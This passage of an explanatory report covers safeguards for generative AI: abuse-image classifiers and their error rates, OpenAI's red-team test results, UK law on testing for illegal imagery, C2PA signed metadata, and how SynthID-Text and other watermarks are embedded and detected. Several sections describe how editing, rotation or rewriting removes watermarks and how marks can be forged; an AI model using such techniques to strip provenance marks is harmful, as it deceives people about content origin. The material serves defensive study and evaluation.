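| One check with a higher threshold (80%, 0.1%) | 200 | 999 |
| Two checks, independent errors | 2.5 | 19,880 |
| Two checks, half of each one's errors shared | 25 | 14,985 |

Overlap therefore makes the second check less useful, but it also means that the second check blocks fewer additional harmless requests. The developer can measure the overlap by running the second check on the abusive requests that the first one missed. If the developer instead tests each check separately on the same collection, it gets two figures of 95 per cent and cannot tell whether 2.5 or 25 requests will get through both checks.

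Two classifiers trained on the same labelled pictures are likely to share blind spots. A check on the prompt and a check on the finished picture use different information, so their blind spots should overlap less. But neither check can detect consent, so if the rules allow sexual images of consenting adults, almost every non-consensual request that looks like a consensual one will pass both. A stricter rule would help much more here than additional classifiers.

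A developer can also set different thresholds for different actions. Reporting someone to the police should require a much higher score than blocking a picture, as well as a human reviewer, because a wrong report could ruin a person's life, while a wrong block is a nuisance. In the example, one check flags 10,940 requests, and reviewers would have to look at all of them to find the 950 that are abusive.

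Better classifiers can reduce that work without missing more abuse. OpenAI estimated from user-uploaded images that its new CSAM classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. In the example, the same improvement would reduce the flags to about 5,700 and raise the share that were correct from 9 to 17 per cent. OpenAI produced the estimate itself, but the gain would still matter if the true figure were somewhat lower.

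### What OpenAI and Runway disclose

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with its safeguards in place. It wrote difficult prompts intended to produce images that break its rules and recorded whether the user would have received a safe image, no image or a prohibited one. These are the results for Sunburst, one of the product's two models:

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Prohibited image shown |
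|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other, including compromising images of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

The safeguards blocked nearly nine in ten prompts in the sexual category. In most other categories, the model usually produced a picture that did not break the rules. The low overall failure rate therefore depends a good deal on what the model drew, and not only on what the filters stopped.

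Some of the test sets were small. The percentages for sexual prompts fit a set of 193 prompts, with prohibited images shown for one prompt by the new version and for four (2.07 per cent) by the previous one, ChatGPT Images 2.0. If so, the new version's true failure rate on similar prompts could be as high as about 2.4 per cent. The extremism results fit a set of only 39 prompts with no failures, so the true rate there could be about 7 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in this column is statistically significant.

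The categories include no separate figure for either of the two harms that matter most here, sexual content involving minors and intimate images of real people. OpenAI says it does run several sets of tests for higher-risk categories around minors. Intimate images of real people could fall under "Sexual" or "Other", so nobody outside the company can tell how often the colleague's picture would get through.

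OpenAI also gives no rate of wrongful refusals. Every prompt in the test was meant to produce a prohibited image, so a system that refused all requests would get a perfect zero in the last column. To measure wrongful refusals, the company would need to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as an illustration for a breast-cancer leaflet or a family at a swimming pool. It presumably has data on wrongful refusals already, since any company running a popular image tool would notice complaints about them. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for a newer version, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

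OpenAI also applies its catastrophic-risk framework to images. It gave two models biology and cybersecurity questions and told them to draw a picture showing their working and answer. Neither model reached the High threshold, but OpenAI still uses a monitor to block images that break its biological safety rules. It says the monitor's accuracy is comparable to its text system's but gives no figures.

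Runway describes similar safeguards for its training data and tests models before release "to the extent legally permissible". The clearest difference from OpenAI is that Runway excludes adult sexual content from that data, which should leave the model with less material to combine. But OpenAI's percentages come from prompts written for its own image models, so they can't be used to judge which company's product is safer.

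OpenAI (2025) says that its classifiers check audio, as well as text and images, in real time. That shows a safeguard exists, but a developer choosing between voice models would also need to know how often it fails to detect a cloned voice.

### Testing for material that is illegal to make

Runway is referring to a real legal obstacle. Red-teamers who get a model to produce CSAM have created it. NIST wrote in November 2024 that US law generally prohibits even attempting to produce such material, and that companies had no legal immunity for red-teaming. Ofcom had reached a similar conclusion about UK law a few months earlier.

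Developers therefore use indirect tests. They can disconnect the image generator and send known abusive prompts to the prompt check, so that no picture can result. They can also test separately whether a model can produce photorealistic children, whether it can produce adult sexual content, and how well it combines other ideas. NIST suggests that a model that can do all three may be able to produce CSAM, but researchers are still working out how far developers can rely on that inference.

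Testers can check more directly whether a model can combine ideas by using a harmless stand-in, such as the child wearing glasses. This cannot show whether the safeguards work, because a classifier for sexual content will not flag glasses. The indirect tests can suggest that a model is dangerous, or that one check responds to known prompts, but they cannot measure how often the complete product would generate abuse imagery.

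Testing for NCII is easier because adult volunteers can consent to the use of their photographs, and testers can also use pictures of people who do not exist.

The UK has begun to remove the obstacle. When ministers proposed a change in November 2025, the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explained that companies could not check whether their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. The resulting *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to create a legal defence for authorised testers, covering offences that involve indecent images of children, faked intimate images of adults and extreme pornography. Testers could investigate both tools made for abuse and ordinary models that someone might misuse.

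The relevant sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but a developer that generates CSAM in a test still risks prosecution unless it has been authorised. Before ministers can authorise particular testers, they must make regulations, which Parliament must approve. The regulations may set conditions and fees, and make it an offence to break the conditions.

According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the authorised testers could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF. The government also promised a group of experts to work out how to prevent leaks and look after the testers. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. Their concern is reasonable, since these sections of the Act permit testing but do not require it. A British authorisation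 gives no protection under American law, so a company with staff in both countries would probably have to keep the tests and any resulting images in the UK.

### Child-safety commitments

OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies voluntarily adopted a set of Safety by Design principles in April 2024. The principles (reproduced in AI Singapore, 2024) commit them to removing child abuse material from training data, testing models repeatedly during development, releasing models only after a child safety evaluation, and continuing to respond to abuse after release. Runway organises its account of child safety around the same principles.

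It is hard to tell how well companies keep these promises. A commitment to "iterative stress-testing" does not specify how many failures are acceptable, so a company could run a few weak tests and still claim to have complied. Companies also promise to evaluate models for child safety before release, but the most informative evaluation may be a crime. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI says it bans developers who fail to fix persistent problems in their apps and looks for banned users who return under new accounts, but outsiders would need figures to judge how often that works.

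OpenAI's model card for its CSAM classifier is better evidence than a general statement because it includes an evaluation that others can examine. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that such information helps people use a child-safety system more effectively and improve it. That seems right, but the card covers a tool for detecting abuse images, so it does not measure how often OpenAI's own generators produce them.

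Counts of abuse material found online are poor evidence of compliance because they do not show which models offenders used. The IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, and its count of AI-generated abuse videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. These increases are alarming, but they cannot be traced to particular models. Different counts can also move in opposite directions. Between the first ten months of 2024 and the same period in 2025, the number of webpages on which the IWF took action rose from 199 to 426, while individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560.

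### Models that anyone can download

People who run a model on their own computers can remove its prompt and output checks. The developer never sees their requests, so it cannot warn them, close an account or add a new phrase to a block list.

Developers also cannot rely on leaving material out of the training data. Offenders train ordinary models further on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, as the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet describes, and some sell the resulting models. The IWF found an anonymous webpage with links to models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims. Redmiles and Troncoso concluded that current methods of filtering images of children out of training data give no protection to openly released models and limited protection to models that stay on the developer's computers.

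The UK Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator for child abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text still marks that section as not yet in force. The government says the offence is aimed at people who adapt models for abuse and will not punish developers whose models they misuse. Companies that host downloadable models can remove the abusive versions, and NIST has suggested a shared database to identify them, but neither measure can retrieve the copies people already have.

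Safeguards on hosted services are still worthwhile. Someone who would make a fake nude image of a colleague with two taps in a popular app may not bother to install a model and learn how to use it, although apps made for the purpose reduce that effort. But a determined offender with a suitable computer will avoid hosted services altogether. A developer that plans to release a model openly therefore has to do its most important safety work before release, including a lawful test of how easily further training can restore the abilities it removed. If they can be restored very easily, the only reliable safeguard left is to keep the model on the developer's own computers.

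## Marking AI-generated content with metadata and watermarks

Developers can help people recognise AI-generated pictures, such as one of a flood that never happened, by marking them when the tool creates them. They can attach signed metadata to the file, hide a watermark in the picture itself, or do both.

### What signed metadata records

The main format for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Records in this format are called Content Credentials. After an image tool generates the flood picture, the developer's software writes a short record stating, for example, that AI generated the picture, which company's tool was used and when. The software adds a cryptographic hash of the picture, signs the record with a private key that only the developer holds, and encloses a certificate naming the developer.

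Anyone with suitable software can check the result. The software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It also uses the public key in the certificate to confirm that the developer signed exactly those statements, and checks that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer. The signature won't match if someone has changed "generated by AI" to "taken with a camera", and the hash won't match if someone has moved the record to another picture. Editing programs that support the standard can add a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the file can keep a history of its edits.

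A valid signature shows who made the statements and that nobody has altered them since, but it can't show that the scene is real. Camera makers use the same standard, and a camera could correctly sign a photograph of a screen displaying the AI flood.

The bigger weakness is that the record sits in the file alongside the picture, and ordinary software often removes it. A screenshot creates a new file containing only what was on the screen. Many platforms compress uploaded pictures and save them without the record, and converting a file to another format can also remove it. Sometimes a program keeps the record but resizes the picture, so the hash no longer matches even though nobody meant to deceive anyone. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges all these problems. OpenAI's public checker therefore gives no verdict on whether an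 OpenAI tool made a picture if it finds no mark.

### Watermarks in images, audio and video

A watermark survives a screenshot more often than metadata does because it is part of what the screen displays. In a simple version, the developer uses a secret key to generate a random pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each pixel, and makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker to match. A detector with the same key checks whether the picture matches the pattern more closely than expected by chance.

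A watermark can change each pixel very slightly because it is spread over so many pixels. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, its brightness typically varies by about 50 steps on a 256-step scale, and the watermark moves each pixel by one step. Chance agreement with the pattern would average only about 0.05 of a step per pixel, so the watermark's signal would be about 20 times as strong. Newer systems train one neural network to add the pattern and another to find it, using cropped and compressed copies so that the detector learns to recognise the pattern in them.

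Audio watermarks work similarly, with changes too slight for listeners to notice. The detector needs a long enough clip, and OpenAI recommends 10 to 60 seconds. A video tool can mark every frame and the soundtrack, which helps when someone posts only a few seconds of a longer video.

Watermarks usually carry much less information than signed metadata. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermarking system, can show that an image probably came from an OpenAI tool, while signed metadata can also give the time and list the edits. OpenAI has therefore used both on images since May 2026. A screenshot loses the metadata but probably keeps the watermark, while a journalist who receives the original file can read the full metadata. Using both is well worthwhile because they don't interfere with each other and mostly different things destroy them.

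### How SynthID-Text marks words

Signed metadata is lost when a user pastes a chat assistant's answer into an email. The developer could instead add invisible characters, which anyone can delete, or keep a copy of every answer, which raises privacy problems. It could also use a classifier that looks for an AI-like style, but these can be unreliable on unfamiliar material and may wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers more often.

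The remaining option is to put a pattern in the choice of words. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes how the software picks without changing the model.

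If a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", the software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a number called a seed. It uses the seed to calculate several scores, each either 0 or 1, for each possible next token. The scores are pseudorandom, meaning they look like coin flips to anyone without the key, but anyone with the key can recalculate them.

The software then holds a knockout tournament. With three rounds, or layers, it draws eight candidates using the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. Suppose it draws these:

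| Candidate | Times drawn | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Score in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| overcast | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The software pairs the candidates at random, and in each pair, the candidate with the higher score for that round wins. Suppose that in the first round, overcast beats grey in the first and fourth pairs, grey is paired with itself in the second, and overcast ties with windy in the third. The software breaks the tie at random and picks windy. In the second round, grey beats overcast and windy beats overcast. In the final, grey beats windy. The model writes "grey", whose scores over the three rounds average two-thirds.

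The next sentence to mention the weather will probably have different words before the gap, so it will have a different seed, and "overcast" may have the advantage. Averaged over all seeds, each word appears with the probability the model assigned it. Dathathri and colleagues call this property non-distortion and show that it holds for each token when every match has exactly two competitors. A developer can strengthen the watermark by putting more competitors in each match, but this makes the writing worse.

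The tournament raises the average score in a way that is easy to calculate for the first layer. If the two competitors are the same word, the winner's score is an ordinary coin flip, with an average of one half. If they are different words, the winner has the better of two coin flips, with an average of three-quarters. So:

average first-layer score = 1/2 + 1/4 × chance that two draws give different words

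When the model is evenly split between "grey" and "overcast", that chance is one half and the average is 0.625. If the model instead gives one word a 95 per cent probability and the other 5 per cent, the average falls to about 0.524. Later layers add less because more of the surviving candidates are the same word.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used a 30-layer tournament, which in principle requires more than a billion candidates for every token, but software can calculate the result without drawing them all. On one test model, the tournament increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57 per cent, so the added computing time is no reason for a developer to leave it out.

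### How the detector tests a text

The detector needs the key and the text but not the prompt or the language model, because the scores depend only on the key and the tokens. For each token, it uses the four tokens before it to recreate the seed and looks up the token's scores. It then averages the scores across the whole text. Without the watermark, they should average about one half, like fair coin flips, so a higher average is evidence of the watermark.

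Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, an explanation from a research group's blog, gives a simplified version of the test. For m layers and n tokens:

z = (mean score − 1/2) / √(1/(4mn))

The denominator is the standard deviation of the average of mn coin flips, so z shows how many standard deviations the text is above one half. Suppose m is 30 and the mean score is 0.52, a figure assumed for illustration. At 200 tokens, the standard deviation is about 0.0065 and z is about 3.1. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 1,000 times. At 1,000 tokens, z is about 6.9, which unmarked text would reach less than once in 100 billion times. At 100 tokens, z is only 2.2, so a short fake bank email could be hard to identify even if a watermarked model wrote every word.

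Those odds depend on the scores being independent. When the same four tokens recur, they produce the same seed, and if the same token follows them, the detector counts the same scores twice. If a page of standard legal wording repeats every phrase four times, it contains only a quarter as many independent scores as the formula assumes, so the real standard deviation is twice as large and an apparent z of 3.1 is really about 1.5. According to Blopig, SynthID avoids this by removing repeated groups before scoring. Real detectors may also give some layers more weight, but the same reasoning applies.

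### Facts, code and light edits

A watermark can only use choices that the model leaves to chance. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached the word "Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", so nearly all the candidates are the same and the scores average one half. If half the tokens in a passage are like that, the mean in the earlier example falls from 0.52 to 0.51, and the detector would need four times as much text to reach the same z.

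Computer code is similar, since the wrong symbol can stop a program from working. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, although comments written for human readers allow more choice of wording. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more optimistic. Replying to a reader in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he argues that code can carry a detectable watermark because programmers can vary names and spacing, and can solve a small problem in many equivalent ways. For those reasons, a long program might well carry a detectable mark, but a ten-line function probably won't.

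Light editing by AI leaves few marked tokens. Suppose a person writes a 1,000-token essay and an assistant corrects 50 of the tokens. If those 50 score 0.52 on average and the rest average 0.5, the whole essay averages 0.501 and z is about 0.3, which is indistinguishable from chance. By contrast, an assistant that translates a text chooses every word, so a Spanish researcher who wrote a paper alone and then had it translated could get a much stronger result than a student who asked for help with half an essay.

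People can also edit marked text. Replacing one token removes its scores and changes the seeds for the next four, so it can spoil up to five sets of scores. If someone replaces one token in ten at random, about 59 per cent of the tokens keep their original scores, and z at 1,000 tokens falls from 6.9 to about 4.1. Heavier editing does much more damage, as Rijo (2026) reports for another company's method in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

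### Anthropic adopts text watermarking

On 11 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would mark their text. Three days later it explained that it was using a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The watermark is part of text generation, so it applies in Anthropic's chat and coding products, in the API that other companies build on, and through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It applies worldwide because Anthropic has no lasting way to limit it to one region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users see no label and cannot turn the watermark off. Claude also attaches C2PA records to supported files such as PNG and JPEG images.

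Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also lists many older models and explains how to interpret a detection result. A positive result suggests that Claude processed the text at some point, but Claude may only have translated or summarised someone else's work. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because it may be too short or too heavily edited for detection, or another company's model may have produced it. The watermark contains nothing that identifies the user, their employer or the conversation.

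Four years earlier, in 2022, Aaronson had devised a version of the same idea at OpenAI, and a colleague, Hendrik Kirchner, implemented and tested it. According to Aaronson, OpenAI's leaders decided against using it, mainly because they feared that customers would dislike it and move to a competitor that didn't watermark. That is a reasonable fear for any one company, and it helps explain why OpenAI left an inexpensive, working safeguard unused until a law required every provider in a large market to have one.

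### The dispute over writing quality

The technology writer John Gruber (2026) strongly objects to Claude's text watermark in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and that a writing tool should always choose the best word for its user's benefit. For example, "leap at the chance" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "jump at the opportunity". 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* similarly accuses AI companies of treating words as interchangeable.

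Aaronson replies that the software was already choosing at random among many answers of about equal quality. If the model rates two phrases equally, it will use each half the time with or without the watermark, and a reader can't tell which kind of randomness determined the choice. Gruber's first essay described a different method, which distorts the model's choices by raising the probability of words on a secret "green" list. SynthID-Text with two competitors doesn't distort those choices, at least on average. Anthropic's description of its own version fits that design, although the company has not published its settings.

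*Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (Gruber, 2026) takes a softer position, allowing that watermarking might not affect quality but calling this highly unlikely. Citing Anthropic's statement about code, Gruber argues that if code is too exact to watermark fully, good prose should be too. But the method already partly accounts for this, because the tournament can change almost nothing where one word is much more probable than the alternatives, in prose or in code.

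The evidence from users supports Aaronson. Google sent some Gemini requests to a watermarked model and others to an unmarked one, then compared ratings across about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 per cent and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02 per cent, both slightly in the watermarked model's favour and neither statistically significant. People who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also found no significant difference in five aspects of quality, including correctness and helpfulness. These are good tests of ordinary usefulness but weaker evidence about fine prose, because few people press thumbs-down over a slightly worse choice of word, and the side-by-side test used a small model to answer everyday questions.

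A better objection is that watermarked answers to the same prompt resemble one another more than unmarked ones do. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, quotes the supplement to Google's own paper on this point. The resemblance arises because two answers that reach the same four tokens get the same seed and the same scores. When the model is evenly split between two words, two unmarked answers will agree half the time, while two answers watermarked with a 30-layer tournament will agree about nine times in ten or more.

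Keyvan describes a small test by the consultant Natzir Turrado, who asked a watermarked model five times for an account of a memorable trip to the seaside. Four of the answers opened in almost the same way. Five answers are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the mathematics also predicts less variety. This matters to writers who press "retry" for something fresh and to researchers who repeat a question to test consistency. Google's paper describes a setting that preserves variety across several responses, but it weakens detection somewhat and requires more computation. Anthropic's claim that watermarking does not affect quality is therefore well supported for single answers but too broad for repeated ones.

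Gruber would object even to a watermark that did no harm to the prose, because only the company with the secret key can check for it. The objection has some force, since publishing the key would let anyone imitate the watermark or work out how to remove it. The EU has adopted the obvious compromise of letting outsiders submit text to a detector.

### What the EU code requires

The European Commission published the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) in June 2026. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act's marking duty, though signing is not conclusive proof. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories, including OpenAI and Meta.

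Commitment 1 requires signatories to use at least two layers of marking for images, audio, video and text in a file such as a PDF. One is a digitally signed record that states whether AI generated or altered the content and includes the time if the system has it. The Code doesn't name a format for this record, but the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the description. The other layer is a watermark that people can't perceive.

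Free-form text needs only the watermark, because it cannot carry metadata. The duty applies to text longer than 200 tokens, about 150 English words, and the Code allows for less reliable detection than in very long text. The limit is sensible because short text holds little signal, but it excludes much of the text that fraudsters send, such as a 120-word fake bank email.

Signatories may also choose to keep logs or digital fingerprints of their output to compare with content that someone submits later, but these cannot replace the marks. The logs may cover only the output, and the Code creates no general duty to record prompts. A single mark can be enough for a product that keeps its output inside a closed device. Developers may also use another technique if they can prove to regulators that it works at least as well.

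The developer also has to preserve existing marks. If a user uploads a photograph with a C2PA record and asks for a change, the system should keep the record where technically possible. Signatories must prohibit customers from deliberately removing such records, except for purposes such as security research. For open-source models, a note in the documentation is enough.

Commitment 2 requires signatories to offer a free way to detect every type of mark they use. Developers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very heavy use of an expensive detector, but never regulators, the police, journalists, researchers or civil society groups. If the public may see a system's output, they must normally be able to use the detector. The result must show whether it came from metadata, a watermark or something else, and the developer must delete the submitted content after the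 check.

Because watermarks are less reliable in text than in other media, a developer may limit the detector to verified experts until better methods become standard. This restriction protects students and employees from anyone who might mistake a weak result for proof, but it also means most people who receive suspicious text can't check it themselves.

### What Google, OpenAI and Meta use now

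According to InfoQ (2026), the large developers have converged on C2PA for signed records of images, audio and video. They use different methods from one another for text.

| Developer | Images, audio and video | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID watermarks in all three | SynthID-Text in Gemini, also available as open-source software |
| OpenAI | C2PA and SynthID on images, SynthID on audio; its video product, Sora, has closed | textGrain in ChatGPT in the EU; optional for API customers everywhere |
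| Meta | C2PA records on Meta AI's output | TextSeal, published by its researchers |

OpenAI's textGrain prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities. One might favour "grey" over "overcast" by 60 to 40 and another the reverse, so that they average out to the original 50-50. The secret key determines which version applies at each step, and the software then makes a fresh random choice using that version's probabilities. OpenAI says this gives it more control than SynthID-Text over the trade-off that Keyvan criticised, between detection and variety.

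*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds on Aaronson's method, which gives each candidate token a secret pseudorandom number and picks the token with the best combination of that number and the model's probability. With a single key, the same prompt would always produce the same answer, so TextSeal switches at random between two keys. Its detector can also search for marked passages inside a longer document, such as two AI-written paragraphs pasted into someone's own essay. The paper describes a method Meta could use for text, but it isn't evidence that Meta AI uses it. Reinisch, in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, mentions a tool for checking Meta AI images, but only as a research demonstration.

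OpenAI and Meta both report that their methods detect at least as well as SynthID-Text. Each company tested its own method and chose the comparison, so these results don't settle which is best. Google and Meta have published code, and OpenAI plans to. This matters more to a smaller developer, because a company with no watermarking specialists can adopt one of these systems instead of designing its own.

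The companies also differ on where they mark text. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's answers only in the EU and lets API customers decide whether to mark theirs, so a fraudster outside the EU can use its models without leaving a watermark. Anthropic marks text worldwide, which leaves fewer gaps but also imposes the drawbacks, such as less variety between answers, on people whose governments haven't asked for a watermark.

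Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published list shows two layers of marking for every kind of media. OpenAI lists a watermark but no signed record for audio, and Anthropic lists a signed record but no watermark for images. The companies may be relying on the Code's exceptions or still adding the second layer, but a regulator would have good reason to ask why the lists show only one layer in these cases.

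Each developer's detector finds mainly that developer's marks. OpenAI offers a public page for checking images, audio and PDFs, but it won't identify a picture made with another company's tool. A journalist with the flood picture may have to upload it to one site after another, and even if none of them finds a mark, the picture may have come from a model that doesn't add any. The Code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by February 2027, either through a shared way to route requests or through a readable sign in the content showing which detector to use.

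## Testing whether marks and detectors work

Suppose a journalist uploads the flood picture to a detector, which reports that AI probably made it. Before publishing that result, the journalist needs to know how often the detector flags real photographs, how often it misses AI-made ones, and how common AI-made pictures are among the pictures it checks.

### What to measure

As with abuse classifiers, lowering a detector's threshold raises both its true positive rate (here, the share of AI-made or marked items that it flags) and its false positive rate. Careful testers therefore fix the false positive rate first, often at 1 in 1,000 or lower, and then report the true positive rate. Otherwise a company could report a higher true positive rate just by lowering the threshold.

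Very low false positive rates are hard to measure. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a test on 10,000 unmarked pictures produces only one false alarm on average. Some researchers instead calculate the detection threshold by assuming that a detector reading an unmarked picture gets random bits, like coin flips. According to Google DeepMind's *SynthID-Image* (2025), that assumption usually fails, so the company favours setting thresholds from the scores of actual unmarked pictures.

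Watermarks need several further tests:

| Measure | What testers check |
|---|---|
| Survival after ordinary edits | The true positive rate after cropping, compression, filters and so on |
| Resistance to removal | The true positive rate after someone tries to destroy the mark without ruining the picture |
| Resistance to forgery | How often someone can get the mark onto a real photograph |
| Loss of quality | How many more defects people notice in marked pictures than in unmarked ones |
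| Interoperability | Whether people can check different companies' marks without trying each company's detector in turn |

A single accuracy figure can hide a detector's failure to catch AI-made pictures. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called AIDE on a collection that was half real photographs and half AI-made pictures. AIDE accepted 99.3 per cent of the real photographs but caught only 0.1 per cent of the AI-made pictures, so its overall accuracy was 49.7 per cent, about the same as guessing. On a feed where only 1 per cent of pictures are AI-made, the same detector would be about 98 per cent accurate and still catch almost none of the AI-made ones.

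### When AI-made items are rare

As with abuse classifiers, most of a good detector's alarms can be wrong if few of the items it checks are AI-made:

share of alarms that are correct = (true positive rate × AI share) / (true positive rate × AI share + false positive rate × real share)

Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and it checks 10,000 items:

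| | 5% AI-made | 1% AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made items | 500 | 100 |
| AI-made items flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Real items flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Alarms that are correct | 83% | 48% |

Catching every AI-made item would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 48 to 50 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 90 per cent, so a developer that plans to scan a whole platform should reduce false alarms first. For the journalist, 99 per cent of the original detector's alarms will be correct if half the pictures that reach the newsroom's checking desk are AI-made.

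### Reading metadata and finding watermarks

Detectors mainly work by reading signed metadata, looking for a known watermark, or inferring from the content alone whether AI made it.

Metadata is the clearest evidence when it survives, because a valid signature won't appear on a file by chance. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and found machine-readable signals in 15 of them. They then posted the files on social media and downloaded the copies they could. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checkers could find, probably because both companies use the SynthID watermark.

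Google DeepMind tested a version of SynthID on 10,000 photographs, using 30 ordinary edits such as rotation, brightness changes, filters and added text. At a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, the detector found the watermark in 99.98 per cent of edited pictures, and in 99.72 per cent when each edit was at its strongest setting. The best of the seven rival versions scored 90.62 per cent and 83.37 per cent on the same two measures. People also rated 1,000 pictures with and without each watermark. SynthID added the fewest visible defects, while a rival that withstood noise and compression very well added the most.

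These results are impressive, but Google DeepMind chose the edits and had developed the watermark to survive edits of this kind. The figures also leave out deliberate attacks. The company says it aims to make large-scale attacks too expensive for outsiders, which is more realistic than stopping a determined attacker who has a copy of the detector.

Independent researchers have tested a wider range of threats. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) applied 34 kinds of edit and attack to 32 watermarking methods, with a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent. Many recent methods survived moderate compression and blurring, but a slight rotation defeated many that were otherwise robust. Attacks that rewrote much of the picture did the most damage. Watermarks added during generation generally survived these attacks better than those added afterwards, but no method survived every edit and attack.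 The researchers calculated their false positive rate using the coin-flip assumption that Google DeepMind rejects, so the real rate may be different, and their ranking of the threats is more useful than the exact scores.

Forging a mark could do more harm than removing one. Millions of pictures have no mark, so one more would not stand out, but a false AI mark on a genuine photograph of a flood would give officials an excuse to dismiss it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), calls this a reversal attack. It recommends linking the watermark to a signed record, so that a checker can recover the record even after a platform has removed it from the file. It also recommends that checkers show where a picture was edited, so that viewers could see that AI had retouched only one corner of a real photograph.

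Microsoft's report advises companies to show the public only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators. It also warns that attackers can learn from a public watermark detector, so companies need extra protection before they open one. This advice is sound, although Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in putting signed records at the centre of the system. The advice conflicts somewhat with the EU's wish for detectors that anyone can use.

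Public access to detectors is patchy so far. In August 2026 the news site Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of them. Anthropic lets only selected users use its text detector, though it plans to widen access.

### Inferring AI origin from the content

The third kind of detector needs no mark, so in principle it can find pictures from any model, including those that people run on their own computers. It looks for statistical traces that generators leave in texture, colour and fine detail. However, these traces change as generators change.

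Ding and colleagues collected 126,600 pictures made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, and the same number of real ones. They tested 15 detectors as released. Most were close to 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached 55.4 per cent. The team's own detector, trained on 5 per cent of the collection, reached 88.5 per cent accuracy on the rest.

That test used new pictures from generators the detector had been trained on. On two other collections, its accuracy fell to 69.8 and 68.3 per cent. On nine generators missing from its training, accuracy ranged from 66 to 82 per cent. In one of the two collections, it flagged 47 per cent of the real photographs as AI-generated, which would make it useless for most purposes.

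*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) found a smaller decline. It measured how often five detectors gave a random AI-made picture a higher score than a random real one. On generators released after December 2024, four of the five did between 2 and 6 points worse than on the full set of 33 generators, and the fifth did about the same. The best detector scored 93.4 per cent on the newer group. This measure doesn't take into account the threshold for flagging a picture, so a detector can score well and still flag far too many real pictures.

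*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for these detectors. Its detector was trained on images from a single generator but was 96 to 99.7 per cent accurate on two collections of images from generators it had not seen. It scored 95 to 98 per cent on pictures gathered online, where most rivals scored between 46 and 75 per cent. But if 1 per cent of the pictures on a feed were AI-made, and the detector misjudged 3 per cent of both real and AI-made pictures, only about a quarter of the pictures it flagged would be AI-made.

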